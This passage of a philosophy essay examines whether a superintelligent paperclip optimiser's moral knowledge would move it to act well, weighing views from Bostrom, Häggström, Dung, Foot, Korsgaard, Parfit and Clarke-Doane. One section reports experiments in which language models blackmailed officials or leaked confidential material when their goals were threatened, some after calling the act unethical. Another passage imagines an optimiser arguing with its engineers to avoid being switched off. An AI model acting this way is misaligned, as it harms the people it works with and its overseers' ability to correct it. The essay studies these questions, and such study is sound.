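Bostrom also suggests that the system might be a flawless planner but lack some faculty that full moral understanding requires. One objection is that this would seriously handicap the system, because it has to predict what people will do, and their moral convictions influence their actions. If predicting people requires understanding morality, and understanding morality moves the system, then it can't outwit us without coming to care about us.

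The false-belief test shows what is wrong with this objection. Beth, who never promised to visit her aunt but thinks she did, sets out for the hospital, as Ann does. To predict whether the house will be empty on Sunday, a machine needs to know what each woman *believes* she ought to do, not whether she is right. It could predict a whole society's behaviour from people's moral opinions, much as an anthropologist can predict which foods people will refuse without deciding whether those foods are really unclean.

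### Müller and Cannon's challenge

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that Bostrom's definitions don't fit together. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reduce the standard argument that AI is dangerous to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They find both premises true when charitably interpreted, but they think the first concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

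Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person who had grown up with the sole aim of counting grains of sand could ask whether this was a sensible way to spend her life, and stop. An AI that greatly exceeded human beings in every respect should be able to do the same. They consider four ways in which it might fail to. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect without ever changing them, or change them without acting accordingly. They reply that human beings sometimes do reflect, change their goals and act on the new ones.

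Some intelligent agents revise their goals on reflection, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that another intelligent agent could fail to do so.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would seldom change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It has to judge both goals by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips. Adopting the other goal would almost always lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its own. Häggström imagines an exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

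An example from Sekatskaya shows why refusing to change one's values is not a sign of stupidity. She imagines a pill that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. We would refuse to take it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because we care about babies *now*. She uses the example to argue that an AI that had truly made human values its own might choose to keep them. But the same reasoning applies to an AI with bad values. A paperclip maximiser would refuse just as firmly to take a pill that would make it care about babies and lose interest in paperclips.

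This explains how a clever agent could keep a worthless goal, but it can't be used against *Motive* without begging the question, because it assumes that the maximiser has only one standard by which to judge its goals. If moral knowledge motivates by itself, learning that its plan was wrong would give the maximiser a second concern, and it would no longer compare its options by counting paperclips alone. Häggström concedes for this reason that his reasoning has "a bit of circularity to it". When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser. He now admits that this answer assumes that stable final goals of this sort are possible, an assumption the Tall Order would undermine.

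### Dung's reply, and what the machine does not know

Dung grants, for the sake of argument, a strong form of *Motive* on which, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a motive to do it. He still thinks this gives us no protection, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how studying ethics affects people. Internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers and give excellent advice without caring at all about doing right. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do it. So if a superintelligence calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it made no sincere moral judgement.

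The reply seems to leave the machine ignorant of something. Let J stand for a sincere judgement that one morally ought to spare people:

Knowing involves judging: G → J

Strong internalism: J → M

The machine is unmoved: ¬M

So the machine does not know that it ought to spare people: ¬G

If *Truth* is correct, there is a fact about what the machine ought to do, and the machine doesn't know it. So Dung can accept *Motive* only by giving up *Knowledge*. A defender of the argument may find this unbelievable, since many ten-year-olds know they ought not to kill people, and the machine was supposed to surpass us in virtually everything.

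How much the machine is missing depends on what wrongness is. If wrongness is just the property of causing needless suffering, the machine's ignorance is slight. It knows exactly how much suffering its plan will cause, so it knows the relevant fact under another description, as someone might know that a glass contains H₂O but not that it contains water. If wrongness is not a natural property of any kind, as Parfit believes, the machine could still know that its plan has the property people call "wrongness", and could identify wrong acts more accurately than we do. But it would resemble the blind person in Smith's example, who uses a device to apply colour words correctly, and it might not understand what "wrongness" means.

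On either view, making the machine more intelligent need not give it the moral knowledge it lacks. According to Dung's internalist, it lacks a motive. *Knowledge* seemed plausible because we took moral knowledge to be the ability to answer moral questions correctly, which a superintelligence would surely have if anyone could. But in that sense of "know", the professor knows as much ethics as anyone, and strong internalism does not guarantee that she will be moved. If knowledge includes having the motive, *Motive* is trivially true, but intelligence no longer obviously brings knowledge. The argument needs a single sense of "know" in which both premises are plausible.

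Some philosophers believe that moral understanding produces the motive to act morally. Plato, as Mackie describes him, thought that coming to know the Good would make rulers just. Someone who holds this view would predict that the professor would begin to care if she understood ethics well enough. Dung's point about what counts as a moral judgement doesn't answer this, because it is a claim about what understanding causes. To answer Plato, he would need the Humean theory or some other argument that understanding doesn't have this effect.

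### A motive that loses

Even if Plato was right that moral knowledge produces a motive, a superintelligence with that knowledge might still do what it knows to be wrong. Bostrom points out that an agent could pursue any course of action if it had standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength". This is an objection to *Strength*.

Imagine an optimiser that can make 1,000,000 paperclips by a process that harms 10,000 people. It has learned that harming people is wrong, and this knowledge leads it to count each harm as equivalent to the loss of *w* paperclips. The value it places on the plan is then

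1,000,000 − 10,000 × w

and it rejects the plan only if this is less than zero, the value of doing nothing. The last column of the table adds a different choice, between the harmful plan and a harmless one that would make 980,000 paperclips.

| Weight of each harm (w) | Value of the harmful plan | Harmful plan or nothing? | Harmful plan or harmless plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | Goes ahead | Harmful plan |
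| 5 | 950,000 | Goes ahead | Harmless plan |
| 100 | 0 | Indifferent | Harmless plan |
| 150 | −500,000 | Refrains | Harmless plan |

At *w* = 0 the optimiser ignores the harm. At *w* = 5 it has a real moral motive, since it would give up 20,000 paperclips to use the harmless method. But if the only alternative is to make no paperclips, it harms all 10,000 people, and refrains from this only when *w* is above 100. At *w* = 5, then, it satisfies the motivation claim in full, but its victims are no better off than at *w* = 0.

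Even a weight above 100 would not make people safe from other plans. If a plan makes P paperclips and harms N people, the optimiser refrains only when w is greater than P/N. A plan that made a billion paperclips by harming the same 10,000 people would raise the threshold to 100,000. For any finite weight, some possible plan makes enough paperclips per person harmed to outweigh it. The optimiser is guaranteed never to harm anyone for the sake of paperclips only if no number of paperclips can outweigh its moral motive. Mackie attributed an overriding motive of this kind to anyone who knew the Form of the Good.

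A realist might say that an agent that fully understood how wrong it is to harm 10,000 people would give the harm its proper weight, which is enormous. This view is coherent, but it goes well beyond the motivation claim, which sets no minimum strength for the motive. People who know how much suffering a famine causes often care more about a delayed train. Anyone who holds the view therefore has to explain why the strength of a motive must match the importance of the fact.

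Lu suggests that a superintelligence might act on its moral judgments more reliably than people, who often form good intentions and then give in to temptation. It could combine its ethical deliberation and its intentions in a single utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, so that no lesser aim could override its moral commitments. That would prevent weakness of will, but the failure at w = 5 has a different cause. The optimiser does precisely what its weights imply, so more self-control would only make it carry out the harmful plan more reliably.

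Sekatskaya rightly distinguishes recognising an obligation from having to fulfil it. She says that moral laws differ from physical laws because a free agent can break them, and that we can blame the agent only because it has this freedom. Yet she also concludes that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent *will* align itself with the objective values. If such an agent is free to break moral laws that it recognises, we need some further reason to think that it won't.

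### What language models say and do

Researchers have begun to compare the moral statements of language models with what the same models do when they can act. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues gave models harmless business goals and then created a conflict, for example by having the company change direction. In some cases, models from every developer in the study resorted to malicious acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors, although these models score well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) adds that some of the models acknowledged in their written reasoning that what they were about to do was an ethical violation, and then did it. This detail matters more for the motivation claim.

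*Principled Under Pressure* reports a more controlled test, in which the researchers present each scenario to a model twice. They first ask the model, as an outside observer, which action is right. They then put it in the agent's position, where it must choose an action that the software records. The gap between the two answers measures how far the model departs from its own verdict, so the researchers need not assume that their own moral opinions are correct. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. According to the paper's full title, this stage decides whether models act on their own moral judgement.

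These look like artificial amoralists, but neither test is a clear counterexample to the motivation claim. An agent can judge what another agent should do without being moved by that judgement, as Jane does with Jeff and the birthday present. The models in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues avoid this problem, since they described their own acts as violations. But they may have had a moral motive that was too weak to prevail, like the optimiser at w = 5. To find out, researchers could offer a model a harmless way of achieving nearly the same result. If it never accepted even a slightly worse result to avoid the violation, it would be much more like the shopper who doesn't care which phone she gets.

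It is also doubtful that the models made moral judgements at all. Lu argues that current language models do not reason morally, since they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, so a model may condemn an act because raters prefer that answer. The models' written reasoning may mislead too, since Lu cites evidence that its correctness is only weakly related to that of the final answer.

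Sekatskaya thinks that arguments about predicting words rest on a confusion between what a model is trained to do and how it does it. If the best way to predict human writing is to build an internal model of honesty, risk and other human concepts, then a system that does so understands those concepts. She may well be right, and if so, it would be a mistake to dismiss everything a language model says about ethics as empty. But a system can understand a concept without making sincere judgements with it, as an atheist can understand what a sin is without sincerely judging anything to be one. Hare's inverted-commas reply also fits language models better than it fits most human beings, because the models learned the word "wrong" from an enormous record of what people call wrong.

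## Whether an optimiser has moral reasons that it ignores

A superintelligence may have reasons to behave well even if nobody can rely on it to do so. Suppose an optimiser drains a reservoir to cool the furnaces in its paperclip factory, leaving a nearby town without water. A realist like Parfit will say that the townspeople's thirst is a reason to leave the reservoir alone, whatever the optimiser wants, and that the optimiser is ignoring this reason. But "ignoring" can describe different states of mind, and a criticism that fits one may not fit another.

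### Unaware, unmoved and outweighed

An *unaware* optimiser does not grasp that it ought to leave the reservoir alone. An *unmoved* optimiser grasps this but has no motive to comply. An *outweighed* optimiser has some motive to comply, but drains the reservoir because it cares more about paperclips.

| Optimiser | Grasps that it ought to refrain | Has some motive to refrain | Refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
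| Unaware | No | No | No |
| Unmoved | Yes | No | No |
| Outweighed | Yes | Yes | No |

The authority claim implies only that if the optimiser ought to refrain, it has a reason to. It includes no condition about the things in these columns, so a realist can say without contradiction that all three optimisers have such a reason and ignore it. The motivation claim rules out only the unmoved optimiser.

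Consistency is a low standard, though. Someone could also say without contradiction that a hospital thermostat has a moral reason to keep the patients warm and ignores it whenever it breaks down, but nobody believes that. A realist who believes the same of the optimiser has to explain how it differs from the thermostat, and why it would still have a reason that nothing could get it to act on.

Chappell's *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* defends irreducible normative properties, but holds that the reasons themselves are usually ordinary natural facts. In this case the reason is that people will go thirsty, and it is a further truth that their thirst counts against draining the reservoir. An unaware optimiser may have forecast the deaths street by street, and so know the reason in more detail than the townspeople do, without knowing that it *is* a reason. Parfit's hotel guest, who hasn't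 noticed that the canal is frozen, doesn't know even the natural fact. So an optimiser with no moral knowledge can still know the fact that is its reason, and ignore it.

### Whether ignoring the reason is irrational

On Parfit's view, all three optimisers have the reason and fail to respond to it. Whether they are also irrational depends largely on what they believe.

An optimiser that believes it has most reason to leave the reservoir alone, but is not moved by that belief, is irrational by Parfit's standard. It is like the guest who concludes "I should jump" and stays at the window of the burning hotel. Chappell similarly says that people who are not moved at all by what they judge to be good are failing by their own standards.

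An outweighed optimiser may have the same belief, and it is then irrational too. But if it believes that the paperclips matter more than the town, it acts in line with its own view of its reasons, and a realist has to criticise that view. An unaware optimiser has no beliefs about moral reasons, so its behaviour can't conflict with such a belief. A realist could still call its goal irrational, as Parfit does with indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, but would need to argue that indifference to other people's thirst is a similar fault.

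The charge of irrationality is therefore easiest to support against the unmoved optimiser, which motivational internalists think is impossible. Dung's internalist would say that if it has no motive to refrain, it never sincerely judged that it ought to refrain. On that view it would be an unaware optimiser, and its beliefs and behaviour would not conflict.

Korsgaard objects that realists make their view trivial if they define a rational agent as one who responds appropriately to reasons. Parfit replies that this is what "rational" already means. He says the claim is trivially true, as it is that doing one's duty is right, and that the substantial truths are about which reasons there are. If he is correct, the realist has to show that the optimiser has a moral reason before calling the optimiser irrational, as with Williams's brutal husband.

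### Wrongdoing without a reason

Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), compares two uses of "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he isn't going home, we will probably take it back. A club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there. The moral "should" is like the secretary's, since it applies whatever the person wants. But the departing member may have no reason to obey the club's rule, so the fact that a moral requirement applies whatever people want doesn't show that it gives them a reason to obey it.

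On this view the optimiser acts wrongly, but it may have no reason to act otherwise. Foot says that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She adds that he need not be irrational, because an irrational act in some way defeats the agent's own purposes. Draining the reservoir serves the optimiser's purposes. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, quotes the end of Foot's article, where she allows that an amoral man may deny having any reason to trouble himself about moral demands.

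Foot also tries to explain why people expect more from morality than from club rules. Strict moral teaching may make people feel that they *have to* do what morality requires, even if they don't believe that anything compels them, just as someone can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards. An optimiser without that teaching would lack the feeling, and Foot's explanation suggests that it might lack nothing else. But the comparison can't establish this, because people who feel as if they are falling are sometimes right, and people who feel bound by morality might be too.

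Foot's account is difficult to apply to machines. A club's rules apply to a member who doesn't care about them, but not to a passer-by, and an optimiser that nobody has taught any morality looks more like the passer-by. A follower of Foot could answer that what matters is how the people who use the word "should" were taught, not whether the optimiser was taught. The townspeople can then truly say that the optimiser should stop. But they are then voicing a demand of their society, which is not what Mackie meant by objective prescriptivity.

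Foot later gave up this position. *Furthering Philippa Foot*, a forum discussion, quotes her explanation that she had still held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and had assumed that reasons must rest on the agent's desires. The comparison with the club does not establish this assumption. It shows that a requirement can exist without giving anyone a reason, but not that moral requirements are of that kind.

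Reasons internalists often reach the same verdict as Foot did in 1972, but for them it depends on what sound deliberation could lead the agent to do. Sound deliberation could lead an optimiser that cares only about paperclips to spare the town only if doing so would produce more paperclips. If the townspeople repair the furnaces, the optimiser has a reason to keep them alive, but it loses that reason once a robot can do the repairs. An internalist can then criticise the optimiser as harshly as Williams criticised the husband, but cannot accuse it of ignoring a reason.

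### Defective agents and shmagents

Korsgaard has a different criticism of the optimiser. She is a constitutivist, meaning she derives the requirements of reason and morality from what it is to be an agent. As Parfit summarises her view, people make themselves into agents by giving themselves laws. Without these acts of will, they would only be places where events occur, or bodies governed by conflicting instincts and desires. A being that acts but ignores the requirements of agency is defective as an agent, much as a house with a leaking roof is defective as a house. If moral requirements are among the requirements of agency, this criticism applies to the optimiser whatever it wants.

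In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) asks why anyone should care about being an agent. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and he thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim Korsgaard considers essential to agency. When told that it is not really acting, the shmagent answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". If it needs a reason to become an agent, that reason cannot come from the nature of agency.

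Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess. A person can stop playing chess and think about whether to start again, but someone who thinks about whether to be an agent is already exercising agency, because weighing reasons for and against doing something is part of what agents do. This is true even of a person deliberating about suicide. So the shmagent who demands a reason has already accepted the standards he claims not to care about.

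This is a good reply to a shmagent who wants to argue, but the optimiser can drain the reservoir without asking anyone for a reason. Ferrero accepts that there could be beings wholly indifferent to agency, and says they pose no challenge to constitutivism because they take no part in the exchange of reasons. That may be enough if the aim is to justify morality to people who ask for a justification, but it leaves the optimiser outside morality's authority unless it really takes part in that exchange. An optimiser that debates with its engineers only to stop them switching it off may not count as taking part. *The Shmagency Question* (2015), a further attempt to defend constitutivism, argues that philosophers on both sides have mistaken the source of agency's authority and have therefore overestimated Enoch's objection.

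Korsgaard's verdict also depends on deriving morality from agency, which Ferrero does not try to do. An optimiser with a single goal might seem to be an unusually good agent, because it has no conflicting desires to unify and chooses means to its end better than any human being. To find a defect in it, a constitutivist must show that agency involves some concern for other people, as Smith has tried to do. The defect also must not be too serious. Ferrero describes constitutivists as holding that a being that systematically fails to follow the norms of agency stops being an agent. If the optimiser's disregard for morality is a failure of that kind, the optimiser is not an agent at all, rather than a defective one.

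| View | Does the unmoved optimiser have a moral reason? | What is wrong with it | What the verdict costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Yes | It fails to respond to a reason, and is irrational if it believes that the reason is decisive | Accepting irreducible reasons that may never move the agents who have them |
| Foot in 1972 | Perhaps not | It acts wrongly | Its wrongdoing may give it no more reason to stop than a club rule would |
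| Reasons internalism | Not if sound deliberation could never move it | It may be cruel or dangerous | Nobody can accuse it of ignoring a reason |
| Korsgaard | Yes, if it is an agent and agency requires morality | It is defective as an agent | Deriving morality from agency, and excluding whatever is not an agent |

### The words "every agent"

Reinforcement learning researchers call almost any system that learns or makes decisions in pursuit of a goal an "agent". If the authority claim used the word so broadly, it would cover chess programs, and it is hard to believe that a chess program ever ignores a moral reason. This is a good reason to narrow the claim, independent of any concerns about superintelligence. The obvious way is to say that only beings able to respond to reasons can have them. How much this excludes depends on what responding to reasons requires.

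Perhaps an agent has a particular reason only if it can respond to that reason. An optimiser that nothing could move to spare the town would then have no reason to spare it. Nor would the husband in Williams's example have a reason to treat his wife better, if nothing could move him to. The claim that morality gives every agent reasons would mean only that it gives reasons to every agent who could come to care. This restriction protects the claim from counterexamples by excluding anyone who might be one, as Harman excluded Hitler. It also makes people's reasons depend on their possible motives, as reasons internalists hold.

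A better requirement is a general ability to recognise considerations for and against things and to be guided by them. The thermostat lacks this ability, but the husband has it, since he weighs evidence and plans his holidays. An optimiser that abandons a furnace design after a bad test result seems to have much of it too, so the claim applies to it, and its indifference to thirst is a gap in an ability it uses elsewhere. On this reading, the claim about "every agent" excludes many goal-directed machines but covers everything that can reason, however callous.

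A critic may answer that responding to evidence and responding to suffering are different abilities, like sight and hearing. A deaf man with excellent eyesight isn't ignoring a fire alarm. A realist can reply that the fire is still a reason for him to leave the building, and that the thirst is likewise a reason for the optimiser. The comparison is imperfect because the deaf man will leave once someone shows him a note about the fire, whereas the optimiser already knows about the thirst. The realist has to insist that the optimiser has a reason but doesn't respond to it.

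The ability to respond to reasons is distinct from intelligence. Chappell points out that children respond to reasons before they have the concept of a reason, and suggests that they do so partly by finding things attractive or repulsive. A toddler who is upset by another child's crying may respond to a reason that a far more intelligent optimiser ignores.

Parfit allows that if we couldn't act differently even if we tried, or couldn't even try, this may undermine the claim that we ought to act differently. The authority claim applies only to agents who ought to do something. So if an optimiser were not required to do anything about the reservoir, it would not be a counterexample to the authority claim, but the claim would not imply that it had a reason to act either.

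It is not clear that the optimiser is unable in the relevant way. It controls the valves and would leave them shut if it preferred to, but it may be unable to come to prefer this. If that inability cancels a requirement, then incorrigibly cruel people have no duty to stop being cruel, which few realists will accept. Parfit discusses a conscientious SS officer whose oath to Hitler makes him incapable of disobedience, and says that when the officer obeys an order to slaughter civilians, his act is in one sense very wrong. A realist can treat the optimiser like the officer, but then has to accept that an agent can do wrong when its own makeup left it no other choice.

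### Following a different "ought"

Even if the optimiser has the reason and knows that it does, this knowledge may not settle what to do. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson that there are normative truths independent of our minds and that we know many of them, but he denies that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do.

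Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. Clarke-Doane says there is another property, "ought-twin", and that we ought-twin *not* to kill the one. Two communities could know everything about both properties, and so agree on all the facts, yet only one of them kills. We could define a similar property for the optimiser, so that it ought-twin to do whatever leads to the most paperclips. The optimiser then knows that it ought to leave the reservoir alone and that it ought-twin to drain it, and it acts on the second.

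A realist will protest that we ought to be guided by what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane grants this, and replies that we also ought-twin to be guided by what we ought-twin to do. The principle that connects knowledge with decision has a twin as well:

I know that I ought to φ → I am rationally required to intend to φ

I know that I ought-twin not to φ → I am rationally-twin required to intend not to φ

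Externalists might answer Clarke-Doane that people can know what they ought to do and have no motive to do it. He replies that he is asking about deliberation, not motivation. This is fair, since someone who felt drawn to both standards would still have to choose between them. A second answer is that "ought" picks out a more natural property than its rival, much as "gold" picks out a more natural kind than "yellow metal". Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose that two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and that the foods one community calls tasty all happen to contain a certain chemical element. That wouldn't mean that this community had better taste. If being natural is itself a normative matter, then it has a rival too, being natural-twin, and the same question arises about them.

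Someone could also deny that the twin properties exist, but this doesn't help against the optimiser, whose standard is simply the number of paperclips. The last answer is that knowing what one ought to do *is* settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. If settling a question is a matter of fact, there is also settling-twin. If it is a matter of commitment, then a commitment settles the question and knowledge does not. He thinks only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, by treating the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do. On their view, though, someone who says that the optimiser ought to stop is not reporting a fact that it has overlooked.

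The argument is persuasive partly because the word "settle" is ambiguous. Knowledge might settle what to do by producing a decision, or by showing which decision is correct. Realists need not claim that it produces one. Parfit says that philosophy "cannot make our decisions", because "What shall I do?", unlike "What should I do?", calls for a decision and not for a truth. But if there are truths about reasons, they show which decision is correct. Clarke-Doane can truly say that draining the reservoir is correct-twin, but a realist will answer that "correct-twin" here just means producing the most paperclips.

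Clarke-Doane does show that the realist has no neutral language in which to make this case, a problem much like the one Finlay found with every word for authority. But it doesn't follow that the optimiser has no reason. The argument also applies to belief, as Clarke-Doane says, since he constructs a twin for every kind of "ought". A juror might know what the evidence shows and still follow a rule on which he ought-twin to believe whichever witness is tallest. The fact that he can do this is little reason to think that evidence has no authority over him.

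### What normative properties do

If an optimiser can know all about its reasons without changing what it does, those reasons may seem idle. The philosopher Frank Jackson raised a version of this worry even for people who behave well. Chappell reports that Jackson thought an act is ruled out simply because it kills many people and saves no one. He found it absurd to say that what matters is instead some extra property that only ethical words can pick out, and he called such properties "ethical idlers".

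Chappell replies that Jackson misunderstands the role of normative properties. They "mark" which natural features merit a response, and what response they merit, but are not themselves the reasons to which we should respond. The deaths themselves count against the act, and its wrongness consists in their counting against it in this way. A good person therefore thinks about the victims, not about wrongness. Clarke-Doane draws a bleaker conclusion from a similar observation. He says that to decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. So he suspects that normative knowledge may not even be *necessary* for deciding what to do.

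In many cases that seems true, but not in all. Chappell describes someone who is unsure whether it is wrong to kill happy chickens painlessly. This person knows all the relevant facts about chicken psychology, including how loosely a chicken's mental states are connected over time, but he doesn't know which of these facts matter. His uncertainty makes sense, and learning more zoology wouldn't resolve it. An optimiser could know the same facts without being uncertain about anything further.

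Chappell also gives realists part of an answer to Clarke-Doane. He argues that goodness can't be described in neutral, non-normative terms, so we can't first pick it out in those terms and then ask whether it is worth caring about. In "This has the property of being good, but is it good?", the first clause already answers the question. The optimiser's standard is different because it does have a neutral description, "produces the most paperclips", so anyone can sensibly ask why the number of paperclips should matter. Chappell's reply works less well against a twin whose whole vocabulary is as irreducible as our own. Its users could say the same about their own version of the question, and neither side could show, in terms that both accept, that the other is mistaken.

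Whether the optimiser has a reason to stop also makes little difference to what the townspeople should do. They may defend the reservoir either way, just as they would against a landslide. It makes more difference to what they can say about the optimiser, because if it has a reason to stop, it is getting something wrong, which a landslide cannot do. A realist who says that the optimiser has no reason because it doesn't care must also say that a person who stopped caring would lose the reason.

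### What such a reason predicts

Suppose an engineer knows everything that motivates the optimiser, and how strongly. She can predict whether it will drain the reservoir. If a philosopher then convinces her that the optimiser has a decisive moral reason not to, she has no grounds for changing her prediction.

She could use the philosopher's claim to work backwards, however, with the help of Parfit's view of fully rational agents:

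R⁺ and B and Q → the optimiser refrains

R⁺ means that the optimiser has most reason to refrain from emptying the reservoir, B that it believes this, and Q that it is fully rational. If R⁺ is true and the reservoir is empty, then B or Q must be false. So the engineer learns that the optimiser either did not recognise its reason or failed to respond to it as a fully rational agent would. But she learns this only after the town has lost its water. To predict the outcome, she would have needed independent evidence for B and Q.

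Granting that the optimiser has a reason to spare the town doesn't imply that moral argument will be useless, either, because that depends on the kind of optimiser. An unaware one might change its behaviour after learning some ethics, if the knowledge motivated it. An outweighed one, like the optimiser at w = 5, might spare the town if doing so meant losing fewer paperclips. An unmoved one wouldn't change its behaviour however much further proof it had that it ought to. All three have the same reason to spare the town, so the engineer can't use that reason to tell them apart.
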